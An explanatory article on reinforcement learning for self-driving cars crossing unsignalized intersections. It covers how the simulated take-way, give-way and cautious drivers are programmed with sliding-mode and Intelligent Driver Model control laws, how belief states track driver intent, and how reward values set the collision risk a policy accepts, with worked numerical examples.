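# Aggressive, give-way and cautious drivers in simulated intersections for reinforcement learning

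## What does a car have to learn in order to cross an intersection?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program gets better at a task by trial and error. Researchers have used it to teach self-driving cars when to cross an intersection. The trials take place in a traffic simulator, so the researchers also have to program the other cars, and what the self-driving car learns depends on how those cars behave. In one line of research, which began in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2017 and 2018, the simulator had three types of driver: an aggressive one who never yields, one who always gives way, and a cautious one who slows down without stopping.

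The intersections discussed here have no traffic lights. In the doctoral thesis *Learning When To Drive in Uncertain Scenarios* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2024), Tram uses "unsignalized" only for crossings that also have no stop or yield signs, where drivers rely on general rules such as giving way to traffic from the right. These rules determine who should go first, but drivers do not always follow them. Some drivers even run red lights, and Tram cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that they injured 115,741 people in 2019. In *Autonomous Driving at Unsignalized Intersections*, a review of the field, Al-Sharman, Edes and colleagues (2024) still consider these crossings a hard problem for machine learning because several drivers interact there and each is uncertain about the others.

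Researchers usually simplify the task by fixing the path of the ego vehicle, the car under the learning program's control, so that the program controls only its speed. *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning* (Tram, Jansson and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulator in which every car follows a fixed path. Where two paths cross, the program must choose whether the ego vehicle passes before or after the other car. It can keep to its set speed and go first, stop in front of the intersection and wait, or keep a distance from one particular car and cross behind it. With up to four other cars in view, that makes six options. An ordinary controller then calculates the acceleration, up to 5 m/s², needed to carry out the choice, so engineers can tune the comfort of the ride separately from the decision.

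### Learning by trial and error

At each time step the program receives an observation, which for Tram and colleagues consists mainly of each car's speed, acceleration, distance to the point where the paths cross, and distance to the edge of the intersection, where a yielding driver would probably stop. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. The simulator then moves all the cars forward a little and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the ego vehicle reaches the far side, hits another car or runs out of time. The next episode begins with new random positions, speeds and driver types.

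The designer sets the car's priorities through the reward. Tram and colleagues gave up to 1 point for a crossing, with less for slower ones, and −2 for a collision. They also deducted 0.1 for running out of time and a little at every step for jerky driving. The relative sizes of these numbers matter a good deal because they are the policy's only measure of how bad a crash is. If a car has used half its time and must either go now or wait until time runs out, going earns a higher average reward as long as the risk of a collision is below 24 percent, ignoring the discounting of later rewards and the penalty for jerks. Isele, Rahimi and colleagues (2017), in *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every time step, which lowers the break-even risk to about 14 percent. A policy seldom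 faces such a stark choice, since it can usually wait for a better gap.

A good action now may pay off only several seconds later. Q-learning deals with this by estimating the Q-value of each action: the total reward to expect from taking that action in the present situation and acting as well as possible from then on. The best possible Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

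Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ the action, $r$ the immediate reward and $s'$ the situation that follows; $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Xie and Liu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving*, set it to 0.99 with four steps per second, so a reward ten seconds away keeps about two thirds of its value. If $Q^*$ is known, the policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value in every situation.

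Nobody knows the true Q-values, and positions and speeds vary too finely for a table with one entry per situation. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the observation as input and estimates one Q-value for each action. After each step, the training program computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation from the reward received and the situation that followed, then adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between this target and the network's estimate. The target also depends on the network's own estimates, so it would shift with every adjustment. To prevent this, programmers compute it with an older copy of the network that they hold fixed for a while. During training, the program also takes occasional random actions, because it can't learn about actions it never tries.

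Experience replay is the other standard technique. The program stores each experience (the situation, the action, the reward and what came next) and trains the network on random samples from the store. Successive moments of one crossing look much alike, and a network trained only on the latest ones would be biased towards recent events. Tram and colleagues' best policy reached the far side in 98 percent of episodes, compared with 53 percent for their best policy without experience replay.

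Xie and Liu tested how well a DQN crosses an intersection when the other drivers are predictable. The ego vehicle crossed among four cars that all moved at constant speed, and it could observe every car's position and velocity. After 2.5 million network updates in each of five training runs, the DQN policies collided in 79 of 20,000 test crossings, or 0.4 percent. A slow search over possible manoeuvres had found a collision-free crossing from every starting position, so all of these crashes were avoidable. The other three learning methods did better, but they all had some collisions, so some of the risk comes from the learning itself even when other drivers are predictable.

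### What a driver intends

The Bellman equation assumes that $s$ contains everything that affects what happens next. This assumption fails at a real intersection because sensors can measure a car's position and speed but not what the driver intends. Two cars 40 metres away at 12 metres per second produce the same readings even if one driver means to stop and the other does not, so a policy that uses only the current readings has to treat them alike.

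Tram therefore defines the full state as the position and speed of every car, plus a hidden variable for each of the other drivers, called the intention. The intention has to cover anything that might make a driver stop or go, whether a traffic sign or inattention. The observation omits the intentions and adds small random errors to the measurements of the other cars. A decision problem with a partly hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

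What the program can do is keep track of how likely each possibility is. A belief state $b$ is a probability distribution over the possible states, given all the observations so far. When the ego vehicle takes action $a$ and then receives observation $o$, the new belief $b'$ is

$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s', a) \int_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)\, ds$$

The integral carries the old belief forward in time using $T$, the probability that state $s$ turns into state $s'$. The factor $O$ is the probability of the new observation if $s'$ were the true state, so states that fit the observation gain weight and the others lose it. The sign $\propto$ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

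This example applies the rule to invented numbers. An approaching driver is at first equally likely to stop or go, then slows slightly. Suppose that 80 percent of drivers who mean to stop would slow at this distance, but only 20 percent of those who mean to go. Multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for stopping and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for going. Dividing each by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. A second sign of the same strength raises the probability of stopping to 94 percent. Watching for longer makes the decision safer, but the driver may reach the crossing before their intention is clear.

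The best policy for a POMDP chooses its action from the belief rather than the state. Computing the belief requires $T$ and $O$, and therefore a model of how drivers with each intention behave. The alternative is to give the network a memory of recent observations and let it learn to recognize the signs of intention.

### Why training happens in simulation

A car would need too many attempts to learn all this on the road. Isele and colleagues trained one version of their network on 250,000 simulated crossings for each type of intersection, and another version on a million. They cut off each attempt after 20 seconds, so 250,000 attempts amount to up to 58 days of continuous driving, and a million to up to 231 days.

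Collisions are the more serious obstacle. An untrained network learns to give a dangerous action a low Q-value only after such actions have led to crashes. At the busiest intersection that Isele and colleagues tried, a car that acted at random reached the far side in 29.9 percent of attempts. They kept their reinforcement learning in simulation for safety.

In a simulator, someone has to program the other drivers. Isele and colleagues had their traffic follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down behind the car ahead, with some random variation in speed and driving skill. The DQN observes only how the cars move, not the formula, and its Q-values come to reflect the habits of those particular cars. In POMDP terms, whoever programs the simulated drivers is writing $T$. Tram and colleagues said their own policy could not count as human-like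 because no humans had driven in its training. They suggested that the policy might continue training in real traffic after the simulator.

### From hand-written rules to learned policies

Cars could already cross intersections by themselves in 2007, using rules that engineers wrote by hand. The best-known demonstration was that year's Urban Challenge, a race that DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, held at a former air force base in California. *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (Urmson, Baker and colleagues, 2009) describes the final, in which eleven driverless vehicles shared the roads with one another and with fifty cars driven by people. Six of the eleven finished. The winner was Boss, a converted Chevrolet Tahoe from a team led by Carnegie Mellon University. At an intersection, Boss let the vehicle that had arrived first go first, and in a tie it yielded to the right.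 If nobody moved for ten seconds, it set off at no more than 5 miles per hour.

*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, 2008) describes how Boss calculated when it could cross moving traffic. The software estimated each approaching car's arrival time by dividing its distance by its speed, which was rounded up for safety. It compared the earliest arrival time in each lane with the time Boss needed to cross from a standstill, plus allowances for system delays and spacing between cars. Boss could go once the earliest arrival time in every lane had exceeded this total for a full second.

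This is a careful version of the time-to-collision rule. *End-to-End Intersection Handling using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a simpler one. At every step, the ego vehicle calculates how long each car would take to arrive at constant speed. It goes if the shortest time exceeds a threshold and otherwise stays at the stop line. A car 40 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second would arrive in four seconds. With a threshold of five seconds, the ego vehicle waits, even if the other driver has just decided to let it through, and it keeps waiting until the braking shows in the other car's speed.

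Isele and colleagues, who used the rule on their own test vehicle, acknowledged that it was reliable and easy to interpret. Their main objection was that it assumes constant speed and so ignores nearly all information about a driver's intent. They pointed to a crash between two driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, where the published analysis listed "failure to anticipate vehicle intent" as one of the causes. The rule also made cars wait unnecessarily. Their study was among the first to replace it with a DQN, which chose at each moment between waiting and going.

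For the comparison, Isele and colleagues set the rule's threshold to the lowest value that caused no collisions. At a busy six-lane crossing, the rule got the car across in time in 39.2 percent of attempts and the DQN in 98.46 percent, but the DQN also crashed in 0.84 percent. At the four easier intersections, the DQN had seven collisions in 40,000 crossings and the rule had none. Averaged over all five intersections, the DQN crossed 28 percent faster than the rule. Although the DQN crashed rarely, Isele and colleagues did not regard its safety as good enough.

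In the same year, two students at Chalmers, Grönberg and Jansson (2017), made the initial study of this approach in their master's thesis, *Autonomous driving in crossings using reinforcement learning*. The 2018 paper, which they co-wrote, developed it further. Tram, the paper's lead author, credits the thesis with setting the direction of his doctoral work. The 2018 paper made the difference between drivers an explicit part of the simulator. Each of the other cars had a take-way, give-way or cautious driver, and the ego vehicle could not directly observe which.

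## How are take-way, give-way and cautious drivers programmed?

Tram and colleagues defined the three types by how a driver responds to crossing traffic. A take-way driver neither slows down nor yields, a give-way driver yields and then continues, and a cautious driver slows down without stopping.

The cars' paths are fixed, so the simulator only has to calculate their acceleration, using a formula called a control law. The Gothenburg researchers used a sliding-mode controller for the simulated drivers in 2018 and 2019, and the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2020 and in the 2024 thesis. Both control laws keep a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but neither accounts for right of way. To make a driver yield, the programmer therefore gives the control law an artificial target to stop behind.

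### The sliding-mode controller

The law from 2018 has two parts. One holds the car at its set speed:

$$a_p = K\,(v_{\max} - v)$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_{\max}$ its set speed and $K$ a constant. The further the car is below its set speed, the harder it accelerates. The other part keeps the car at a distance from a target vehicle:

$$a_{sm} = \frac{1}{c_2}\left(-c_1 x_2 + \mu\,\mathrm{sign}(\sigma)\right), \qquad \sigma = c_1 x_1 + c_2 x_2$$

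In this formula, $x_1 = p^t - p$ is the target's position minus the car's own, and $x_2 = v^t - v$ is the target's speed minus the car's own. The function $\mathrm{sign}(\sigma)$ equals +1 when $\sigma$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $\mu$ tune the comfort of the ride. The car applies the lower of the two accelerations $a_p$ and $a_{sm}$.

The variable $\sigma$ is zero when the car closes in on its target at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, which is the ideal approach. If the car is closing in more slowly, $\sigma$ is positive and the switching term $\mu\,\mathrm{sign}(\sigma)$ lets it go faster. If it is closing in too fast, the term changes sign and adds braking. The car ends up "sliding" along the line $\sigma = 0$, which gives the method its name. Tram and colleagues measure each position as the distance left to the crossing point, so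 $x_1$ is negative when the target is ahead, and $c_1$ must also be negative for the law to work this way.

Suppose the constants make the ideal closing speed 0.3 times the gap per second, which is 12 m/s at 40 metres and 6 m/s at 20 metres. With a strong enough switching term, a car with a set speed of 12 m/s would hold that speed until it was 40 metres from a stationary target. It would then start braking at 3.6 m/s² and brake less hard as it slowed.

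The target does not have to be a real vehicle. In the 2018 paper, the ego vehicle uses the same law to stop in front of the intersection, with the target's speed set to zero and its position set to the start of the intersection. In *Learning When to Drive in Intersections*, Tram, Batkovic and colleagues (2019) programmed all three types of driver by giving the sliding-mode controller different target values. Their take-way driver aims for its reference speed. Their give-way driver stops at the start of the intersection and waits until crossing traffic has passed. Their cautious driver slows without stopping, but the definition doesn't specify by how much, so slowing from 12 m/s to either 10 m/s or walking pace would qualify.

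### The Intelligent Driver Model

In *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020) programmed the other drivers with the IDM instead. Tram also used it in his thesis, partly because earlier researchers had obtained promising results with it on real traffic data. One of these groups had used it to infer drivers' intentions at urban intersections.

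The model comes from the study of traffic jams. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce several kinds of congestion seen on German freeways. They wanted a simple model whose parameters all had an intuitive meaning, and they counted it as an advantage that its cars never run into the one ahead. In Tram's notation, the acceleration of car $n$ is

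$$\dot v_n = a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v_n}{v_n^{\text{desired}}}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{d^*}{d_n}\right)^{2}\right]$$

$$d^* = d_0 + v_n T_{\text{gap}} + \frac{v_n\,\Delta v_n}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,\alpha_b}}$$

The last column of this table gives illustrative values for a later example. They do not come from any of the studies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\dot v_n$ | acceleration of car $n$ | the result |
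| $v_n$ | its speed | 12 m/s |
| $v_n^{\text{desired}}$ | the speed its driver would choose on an empty road | 15 m/s |
| $d_n$ | distance to the vehicle ahead | varies |
| $\Delta v_n$ | speed of car $n$ minus speed of the vehicle ahead | 12 m/s if that vehicle is stationary |
| $d^*$ | the gap the driver wants at this moment | calculated |
| $d_0$ | minimum gap, kept even at a standstill | 2 m |
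| $T_{\text{gap}}$ | desired time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1 s |
| $a_{\max}$ | maximum acceleration | 1.5 m/s² |
| $\alpha_b$ | comfortable braking | 2 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | exponent that shapes how acceleration fades near the desired speed | 4 |

The first two terms in the square brackets describe driving on an empty road. A car at rest accelerates at $a_{\max}$, and its acceleration falls to zero as it reaches its desired speed. With an exponent of 1, the acceleration would fall linearly with speed, and with a very large exponent it would stay close to its maximum until the car had almost reached its desired speed. Treiber and colleagues expected the most realistic behaviour to lie in between and used 4.

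The third term is the braking. It depends on the ratio of the gap the driver wants to the gap there is. The wanted gap has a fixed part, a part that grows with speed and a part that grows with how fast the car is catching up. When two cars travel at the same speed, the last part disappears, and a driver at 12 m/s with the values in the table wants 14 metres. (The original formula also has a part that grows with the square root of speed, but Treiber and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity.)

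What matters most at an intersection is how the model brakes for something stationary. In that case $\Delta v_n$ equals the car's whole speed $v$, and at a fast approach the catching-up part of $d^*$ outweighs the others. If it is the only part kept, the braking term becomes

$$a_{\max}\left(\frac{d^*}{d}\right)^2 \approx \frac{v^4}{4\,\alpha_b\,d^2} = \frac{b_k^2}{\alpha_b}, \qquad b_k = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

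The quantity $b_k$ is the constant braking that would just stop the car at the obstacle. At 12 m/s and 72 metres it is 1 m/s², half the comfortable value, and the approximation gives only 0.5 m/s² because the driver has room to leave most of the braking for later. At 24 metres $b_k$ is 3 m/s², above the comfortable value, and the approximation gives 4.5 m/s². Treiber and colleagues describe this as a deliberate overreaction that brings an emergency back under control. In both cases the braking moves towards the comfortable value as the car gets closer.

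### One formula for two driver types

The IDM describes a single lane, so a car that follows it does not slow down for an intersection. To make a driver give way, Tram changes two inputs. The distance to the vehicle ahead, $d_n$, becomes the distance to the start of the intersection, and the speed of the vehicle ahead becomes zero. The driver then behaves as if a car were parked at the stop line. A take-way driver's inputs describe only the real car ahead, if there is one.

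*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) applies the same technique to the ego vehicle, a 12-metre truck. The truck's "stop" action places an imaginary vehicle just before the intersection, and the IDM slows the truck to a halt behind it. If the truck has already passed the stop line, the action applies maximum braking.

The values in the table above show how far apart the two types are. At 12 m/s, the empty-road part of the formula is the same for both:

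$$1.5\left[1-\left(\tfrac{12}{15}\right)^4\right] = 1.5 \times 0.590 = 0.89 \text{ m/s}^2$$

For a take-way driver with no car ahead, this is the whole answer. A give-way driver also has a braking term, and the wanted gap to the imaginary car is

$$d^* = 2 + 12\times 1 + \frac{12\times 12}{2\sqrt{1.5\times 2}} = 14 + 41.6 = 55.6 \text{ m}$$

At 60 metres from the line, the braking term is 1.5 × (55.6/60)² = 1.29 m/s². Subtracting this from 0.89 gives −0.40 m/s², so the car brakes gently. The same calculation at three distances gives:

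| Distance to the stop line | Give-way driver | Take-way driver, clear road |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | +0.16 m/s² | +0.89 m/s² |
| 60 m | −0.40 m/s² | +0.89 m/s² |
| 40 m | −2.0 m/s² | +0.89 m/s² |

Each row describes a car travelling at 12 m/s when it reaches that distance. At 80 metres the give-way driver is still speeding up slightly, because it is below its desired speed and the line is far away. It begins to brake at about 72 metres and stops about 2 metres short of the line, which is the minimum gap. The programmer only has to remove the imaginary car to let it go again.

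In the example, both drivers have the same desired speed, following distance and braking habits, so the take-way driver is not aggressive in the ordinary sense. Those parameters describe a driving style, while the driver's intention depends only on whether the imaginary car is there. A programmer could combine any style with either intention, for instance by giving a fast driver with a short time gap the intention to yield.

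A real car in front can also make different types of driver behave alike. If a take-way driver at 12 m/s comes up behind a car that has stopped 40 metres ahead, the formula gives an acceleration of −2.0 m/s², the same as for a give-way driver 40 metres from the line. Tram points out that in his simulator, once one car yields, all the cars behind it stop too, whatever their intentions.

Tram treats the sliding-mode controller and the IDM as interchangeable, since both keep a minimum distance from a target by adjusting the acceleration. But with the constants used in these examples, a give-way driver under the IDM is already slowing down at 60 metres, whereas one under the sliding-mode controller holds its speed until 40 metres and then brakes more firmly. Other constants would make the two approaches more similar, so anyone who wants to recognize a give-way driver by its braking needs to know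 which control law and which constants the programmer chose.

### The cautious driver

The IDM has no setting for slowing down without stopping, so in his thesis Tram models a cautious driver as a give-way driver who switches to take-way after two seconds. This is meant to imitate a driver who first slows down so they can still yield, then speeds up if there is no conflict.

With the same example values, a cautious driver who starts 60 metres from the line at 12 m/s slows to about 10.6 m/s in the first two seconds and is then about 37 metres away. At that moment the imaginary car disappears, the acceleration jumps from −1.0 to +1.1 m/s², and the driver speeds up towards the intersection. A take-way driver with the same start would be travelling at 13.4 m/s after the same two seconds. Until the switch, the cautious driver moves exactly like a give-way driver, because both follow the same formula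 with the same inputs.

A fixed delay models caution only crudely. In the thesis, the cautious driver switches because there is no conflict, but with a fixed delay it switches after two seconds whether or not another car is coming. How much the driver slows also depends on where it starts. From 100 metres away at 12 m/s, the example driver would switch before it had braked noticeably, and its speed would never fall below 12 m/s, so it would not behave cautiously. A driver that started very close to the intersection might reach the line before switching.

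### What else the simulators vary

Besides the driver types, the studies draw the number of cars, their starting positions and their speeds at random, as this table shows.

| Study | Control law | Other cars | Starting distance | Speed | Driver types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tram and colleagues, 2018 | sliding mode | 1 to 4 | random | random | take way, give way and cautious, in unstated proportions |
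| Tram and colleagues, 2019 | sliding mode | up to 4 | 10 to 55 m | 10 to 30 m/s at the start | the same three, chosen at random |
| Hoel and colleagues, 2020 | IDM, time gap 1 s | 1 to 4 | 10 to 55 m | desired speed 8 to 12 m/s | three quarters continue, one quarter stop |
| Tram, 2024 | IDM | up to a set maximum | random along the lane | starting and desired speeds both random | yield and take way in the belief-state experiments |

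The road layout also varies. In the 2019 study, the ego vehicle had to pass one crossing point, or two that were 4 to 40 metres apart. In the 2020 study, the other cars came from one direction or both, and the ego vehicle always started at 10 m/s, 50 to 60 metres from the intersection.

The studies replace cars that leave the intersection in different ways. When a car in the 2020 simulator reaches the end of its road, the program moves it back to the other side of the intersection. The simulator in Tram's thesis deletes a car once it has crossed, then adds a new one at the start of the lane at a random later time, with a new speed, desired speed and intention. The ego vehicle may therefore meet more drivers in one episode than it can detect at any moment. For the belief-state experiments, Tram made sure that at least one car would reach the intersection at the same time as the ego vehicle.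 This makes a collision more likely if the policy misjudges the other driver, so the encounters were harder than random placement would produce.

Some of these ranges may prevent give-way drivers from yielding. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 90 metres to stop from 30 m/s, but the starting positions in the 2019 simulator go no higher than 55 metres. If those positions are distances to the crossing, as in the 2020 study, and the 5 m/s² limit applies to every driver's braking, the fastest give-way drivers cannot stop in time and would run through the intersection much as a take-way driver does. At the 2020 speeds, this problem is confined to cars that start very close, because stopping from 12 m/s takes only 14.4 metres.

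The mix of driver types matters because it sets the probability a policy should assign to a driver stopping before the driver shows any sign of intent. In the earlier example, one sign of slowing raised that probability from 50 to 80 percent. Only a quarter of drivers stop in the 2020 simulator, so the same sign raises the probability from 25 to 57 percent, and a second sign raises it to 84 percent. If a third of drivers stopped, the first sign would raise it to 67 percent. The 2018 paper doesn't state its proportions, so this calculation can't be done for its drivers. A policy trained on one mix can also take too many risks or wait too long when the mix changes, even if each type drives exactly as before.

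### The same names for different drivers

The names stayed much the same from 2018 to 2024, but the drivers' programmed behaviour changed. The give-way driver of 2019 stops and waits until crossing traffic has passed. The corresponding driver in the study by Hoel and colleagues stops regardless of what the ego vehicle does and has no stated condition for moving off again. The two rules therefore create different problems for a policy.

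The take-way driver's behaviour changed less, since it never yields in any of the studies, but its speed changed a good deal. A driver who keeps going at 30 m/s is travelling at 108 km/h, a motorway speed, while the fastest desired speed in 2020 was 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The ego vehicle has far less time to react to the faster driver.

The cautious driver varies most between studies. In the 2018 and 2019 papers it slows by an unspecified amount, and in Tram's thesis it is a give-way driver with a two-second timer. The 2020 study has no cautious driver, since every driver either stops or continues. Tram's belief-state experiments also sort drivers only into yield and take way. A cautious driver would not fit either category for long, because it first yields and then takes way.

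"Take way" and "give way" are also the names of two of the ego vehicle's actions in the 2019 and 2020 studies. The policy can reverse a "give way" action at its next decision, a quarter of a second later in the 2020 simulator, but it cannot change a driver's type, which is a hidden setting.

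## What does each driver type mean for crossing safely?

Whether the ego vehicle can cross safely depends on where the other car will be when the ego vehicle reaches the conflict zone, the area where their paths cross. The encounter below shows how much the other car's position differs between the three driver types. Its numbers are invented, except that the cars are 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, as in the 2019 simulator of Tram and colleagues.

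The ego vehicle is 50 metres from the conflict zone, travelling at its set speed of 10 m/s. The zone is 2 metres across, the width of the other car, so the ego vehicle travels 6 metres from when its front enters until its rear leaves. If it keeps its speed, it occupies the zone from 5.0 to 5.6 seconds. The other car is 60 metres from the zone, travelling at 12 m/s. For simplicity, it brakes and accelerates at constant rates, and its stop line is at the edge of the zone.

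A take-way driver keeps driving at 12 m/s and reaches the zone at 5.0 seconds, so the two cars collide. A give-way driver brakes at 1.2 m/s², just enough to stop at the line after 10 seconds. The ego vehicle can cross in front of it, even though the other car is still moving at 6 m/s and is 15 metres away when the ego vehicle enters the zone.

A cautious driver brakes exactly like the give-way driver for two seconds, slowing to 9.6 m/s. The outcome then depends on how the programmer defined caution. If the driver holds 9.6 m/s, it arrives at 6.0 seconds, 0.4 seconds after the ego vehicle has left. If it accelerates back to 12 m/s at 2 m/s², as a driver who switches to take-way might, it arrives at about 5.3 seconds and the cars collide.

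| Driver | At 2.0 s | At 2.5 s | At 4.0 s | In the conflict zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take way | 36.0 m, 12.0 m/s | 30.0 m, 12.0 m/s | 12.0 m, 12.0 m/s | 5.0 to 5.5 s |
| Give way | 38.4 m, 9.6 m/s | 33.8 m, 9.0 m/s | 21.6 m, 7.2 m/s | never |
| Cautious, holds its speed | 38.4 m, 9.6 m/s | 33.6 m, 9.6 m/s | 19.2 m, 9.6 m/s | 6.0 to 6.6 s |
| Cautious, speeds up again | 38.4 m, 9.6 m/s | 33.4 m, 10.6 m/s | 15.8 m, 12.0 m/s | 5.3 to 5.8 s |

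The middle columns give the other car's distance from the zone and its speed. After two seconds, the take-way driver is easy to recognize because it is 2.4 m/s faster than the others. The other three rows are identical at that point, but one ends in a safe crossing, one in a near miss and one in a collision.

### The last chance to stop

At 10 m/s the ego vehicle needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s², so it has to start braking by 2.5 seconds. At 5 m/s², the limit in the Gothenburg simulators, it needs only 10 metres and can wait until 4.0 seconds, assuming the brakes reach full force at once. Hoel and colleagues also limited how fast the acceleration could change, to 5 m/s³, so their ego vehicle would take one second to build up to 5 m/s² and would have to start braking by about 3.5 seconds.

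The cautious driver can therefore be the hardest of the three to judge. It behaves like the give-way driver until 2.0 seconds, half a second before the last chance to stop comfortably. By 2.5 seconds, a cautious driver that holds its speed is only 0.6 m/s faster than a give-way driver and about 15 centimetres closer. One that speeds up again is easier to spot because it is 1.6 m/s faster. A policy that also observes acceleration, as in the 2018 study, could notice either change sooner, but the policy in Tram's thesis doesn't observe acceleration.

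Tram gives a similar example in which all three types approach at 12 m/s. It becomes certain that a driver will stop only three seconds after the first braking, and he notes that passengers might find that wait too conservative. In the encounter above, a three-second wait would leave too little time for a comfortable stop but enough for a firm one.

### Four zones on the way across

After watching his fully trained policies drive, Tram divided the ego vehicle's path into four zones. In the first, the policy can gather information by observing how the other cars behave over time. The second, the critical decision zone, is as long as the distance the ego vehicle needs to stop, so the policy must choose between stopping and going by the time the vehicle enters it. The third is the conflict zone, and the fourth is the safe zone, where the vehicle returns to normal driving.

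The ego vehicle in the encounter gathers information from 50 to 25 metres and is then committed, unless it brakes harder than is comfortable. In one of the collisions Tram analysed, the policy braked too little while gathering information, chose the wrong action in the decision zone and hit another car in the conflict zone.

The zones help explain why no approach speed is best in every respect. A faster car spends less time in the conflict zone but has a longer decision zone. Doubling the speed halves the time in the conflict zone and quadruples the stopping distance.

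| Ego vehicle's speed | Time in the conflict zone | Distance to stop at 2 m/s² | Last chance to brake before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 1.2 s | 6 m | 1.25 s |
| 10 m/s | 0.6 s | 25 m | 2.5 s |
| 15 m/s | 0.4 s | 56 m | 3.75 s |

If the ego vehicle is allowed to exceed 10 m/s and accelerates at 1 m/s² from the start, it leaves the zone at about 4.6 seconds, ahead of every driver in the first table. However, after the first 1.5 seconds it can no longer stop comfortably, and its lead over the take-way driver is less than half a second. If that driver also accelerated at 1 m/s², it would arrive at 4.2 seconds and the cars would collide.

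Slowing down has the opposite effect. If the ego vehicle brakes at 1 m/s² for two seconds and then holds 8 m/s, it reaches the zone at 6.0 seconds, one second later than before. Its last chance to stop comfortably moves from 2.5 to 4.0 seconds, so it can observe the other driver for 1.5 seconds longer. By then a give-way driver is travelling at 7.2 m/s and a steady cautious driver at 9.6 m/s, which makes them much easier to distinguish.

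The delay also changes which drivers are dangerous. The take-way driver now leaves the zone half a second before the ego vehicle arrives, and the cautious driver who sped up has just cleared it by then. The steady cautious driver, previously a near miss, now arrives when the ego vehicle does. Slowing down helps here mainly because the policy can still act on what it observes.

Tram observes that if the other drivers' intentions were known, the only problem left would be scheduling, which means choosing the speeds that get the car across fastest.

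### Two ways to be wrong

A policy can mistake a take-way driver for a give-way driver and cross in front of it, which causes a collision in this encounter. It can also make the reverse mistake and stop for a driver who was going to stop anyway.

The reverse mistake usually delays the ego vehicle. For example, the ego vehicle might brake at 2.5 seconds, stop at the edge of the zone, and set off only when the give-way driver has stopped completely at 10 seconds. Accelerating at 2 m/s², it would leave the zone at 12.4 seconds instead of 5.6. The wait can be much longer with the 2019 version of the give-way driver, which stays at the line until crossing traffic has passed. If the ego vehicle also waits, neither car moves. In Tram's belief-state experiments, which compared several ways of handling uncertainty about intentions, deadlocks ended between 0.3 and 7.3 percent of episodes, depending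 on the method. A policy given the true intentions had no deadlocks.

A policy that causes fewer collisions also tends to complete fewer crossings. In one of Tram's methods, the policy treats a driver as yielding only if the estimated probability of yielding exceeds a threshold, which he varied from 0.5 to 0.99. Higher thresholds reduced collisions, but the ego vehicle more often ended the episode stopped safely short of the intersection, and its successful crossings took longer.

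A cautious driver slows down but may speed up again, so mistaking it for a give-way driver leads to a collision if it does and a near miss if it doesn't. Mistaking it for a take-way driver delays the crossing by a few seconds at most, because a cautious driver will not stop and wait.

### How the reward sets the acceptable risk

The break-even risk worked out earlier was for a car that had to go at once or run out of time. The same reasoning applies when the car can wait and cross later. Let $R_{\text{go}}$ be the reward for crossing now without a collision, $R_{\text{wait}}$ the reward for waiting and crossing later, and $C$ the cost of a collision. If $p$ is the probability that crossing now ends in a collision, crossing pays when

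$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{go}} - p\,C > R_{\text{wait}}, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{R_{\text{go}} - R_{\text{wait}}}{R_{\text{go}} + C}$$

For example, if the reward is 0.8 for crossing now, 0.6 for waiting and -2 for a collision, the limit is 0.2/2.8, or about 7 percent. Ignoring its penalty for jerk, the 2018 reward function of Tram and colleagues would give 0.8 and 0.6 for crossings that took 5 and 10 seconds out of a possible 25. If only take-way and give-way drivers exist, the ego vehicle should cross only when the chance of a take-way driver is below 7 percent, which corresponds to a yield threshold of 0.93. If the collision reward is -1 instead, the limit rises to 0.2/1.8, or about 11 percent.

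Halving the collision penalty therefore raises the acceptable risk by only about half. The reward for waiting has a more direct effect. If it were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the acceptable risk would fall from 7 to 3.6 percent. Lowering the acceptable risk to 0.1 percent through the collision penalty alone would require a penalty of about 199.

The limit also determines how much evidence the policy needs. In the earlier belief example, the chance of a take-way driver was 6 percent after two signs of slowing, just under the limit. With the 2020 mix of drivers, the chance was still 16 percent, so the policy would need a third.

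Cautious drivers add to the risk of a collision without looking like take-way drivers. Suppose the policy assigns the other driver a 5 percent probability of being take-way, 90 percent of being give-way and 5 percent of being cautious, and half of all cautious drivers speed up again. The chance of a collision if the ego vehicle crosses is then 7.5 percent, so it should wait. A policy that counted only take-way drivers would estimate the risk at 5 percent and cross.

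The Gothenburg studies used different rewards, which imply different limits on the collision risk a policy should accept. In 2019, a success earned 1, a collision −1 and running out of time +0.5. Tram and colleagues chose the positive value to outweigh the average penalty for uncomfortable driving, so that an episode that timed out would still score above zero. If the only alternative to going is to wait until time runs out, the limit is 25 percent. With the 2018 timeout reward of −0.1, it would have been 55 percent.

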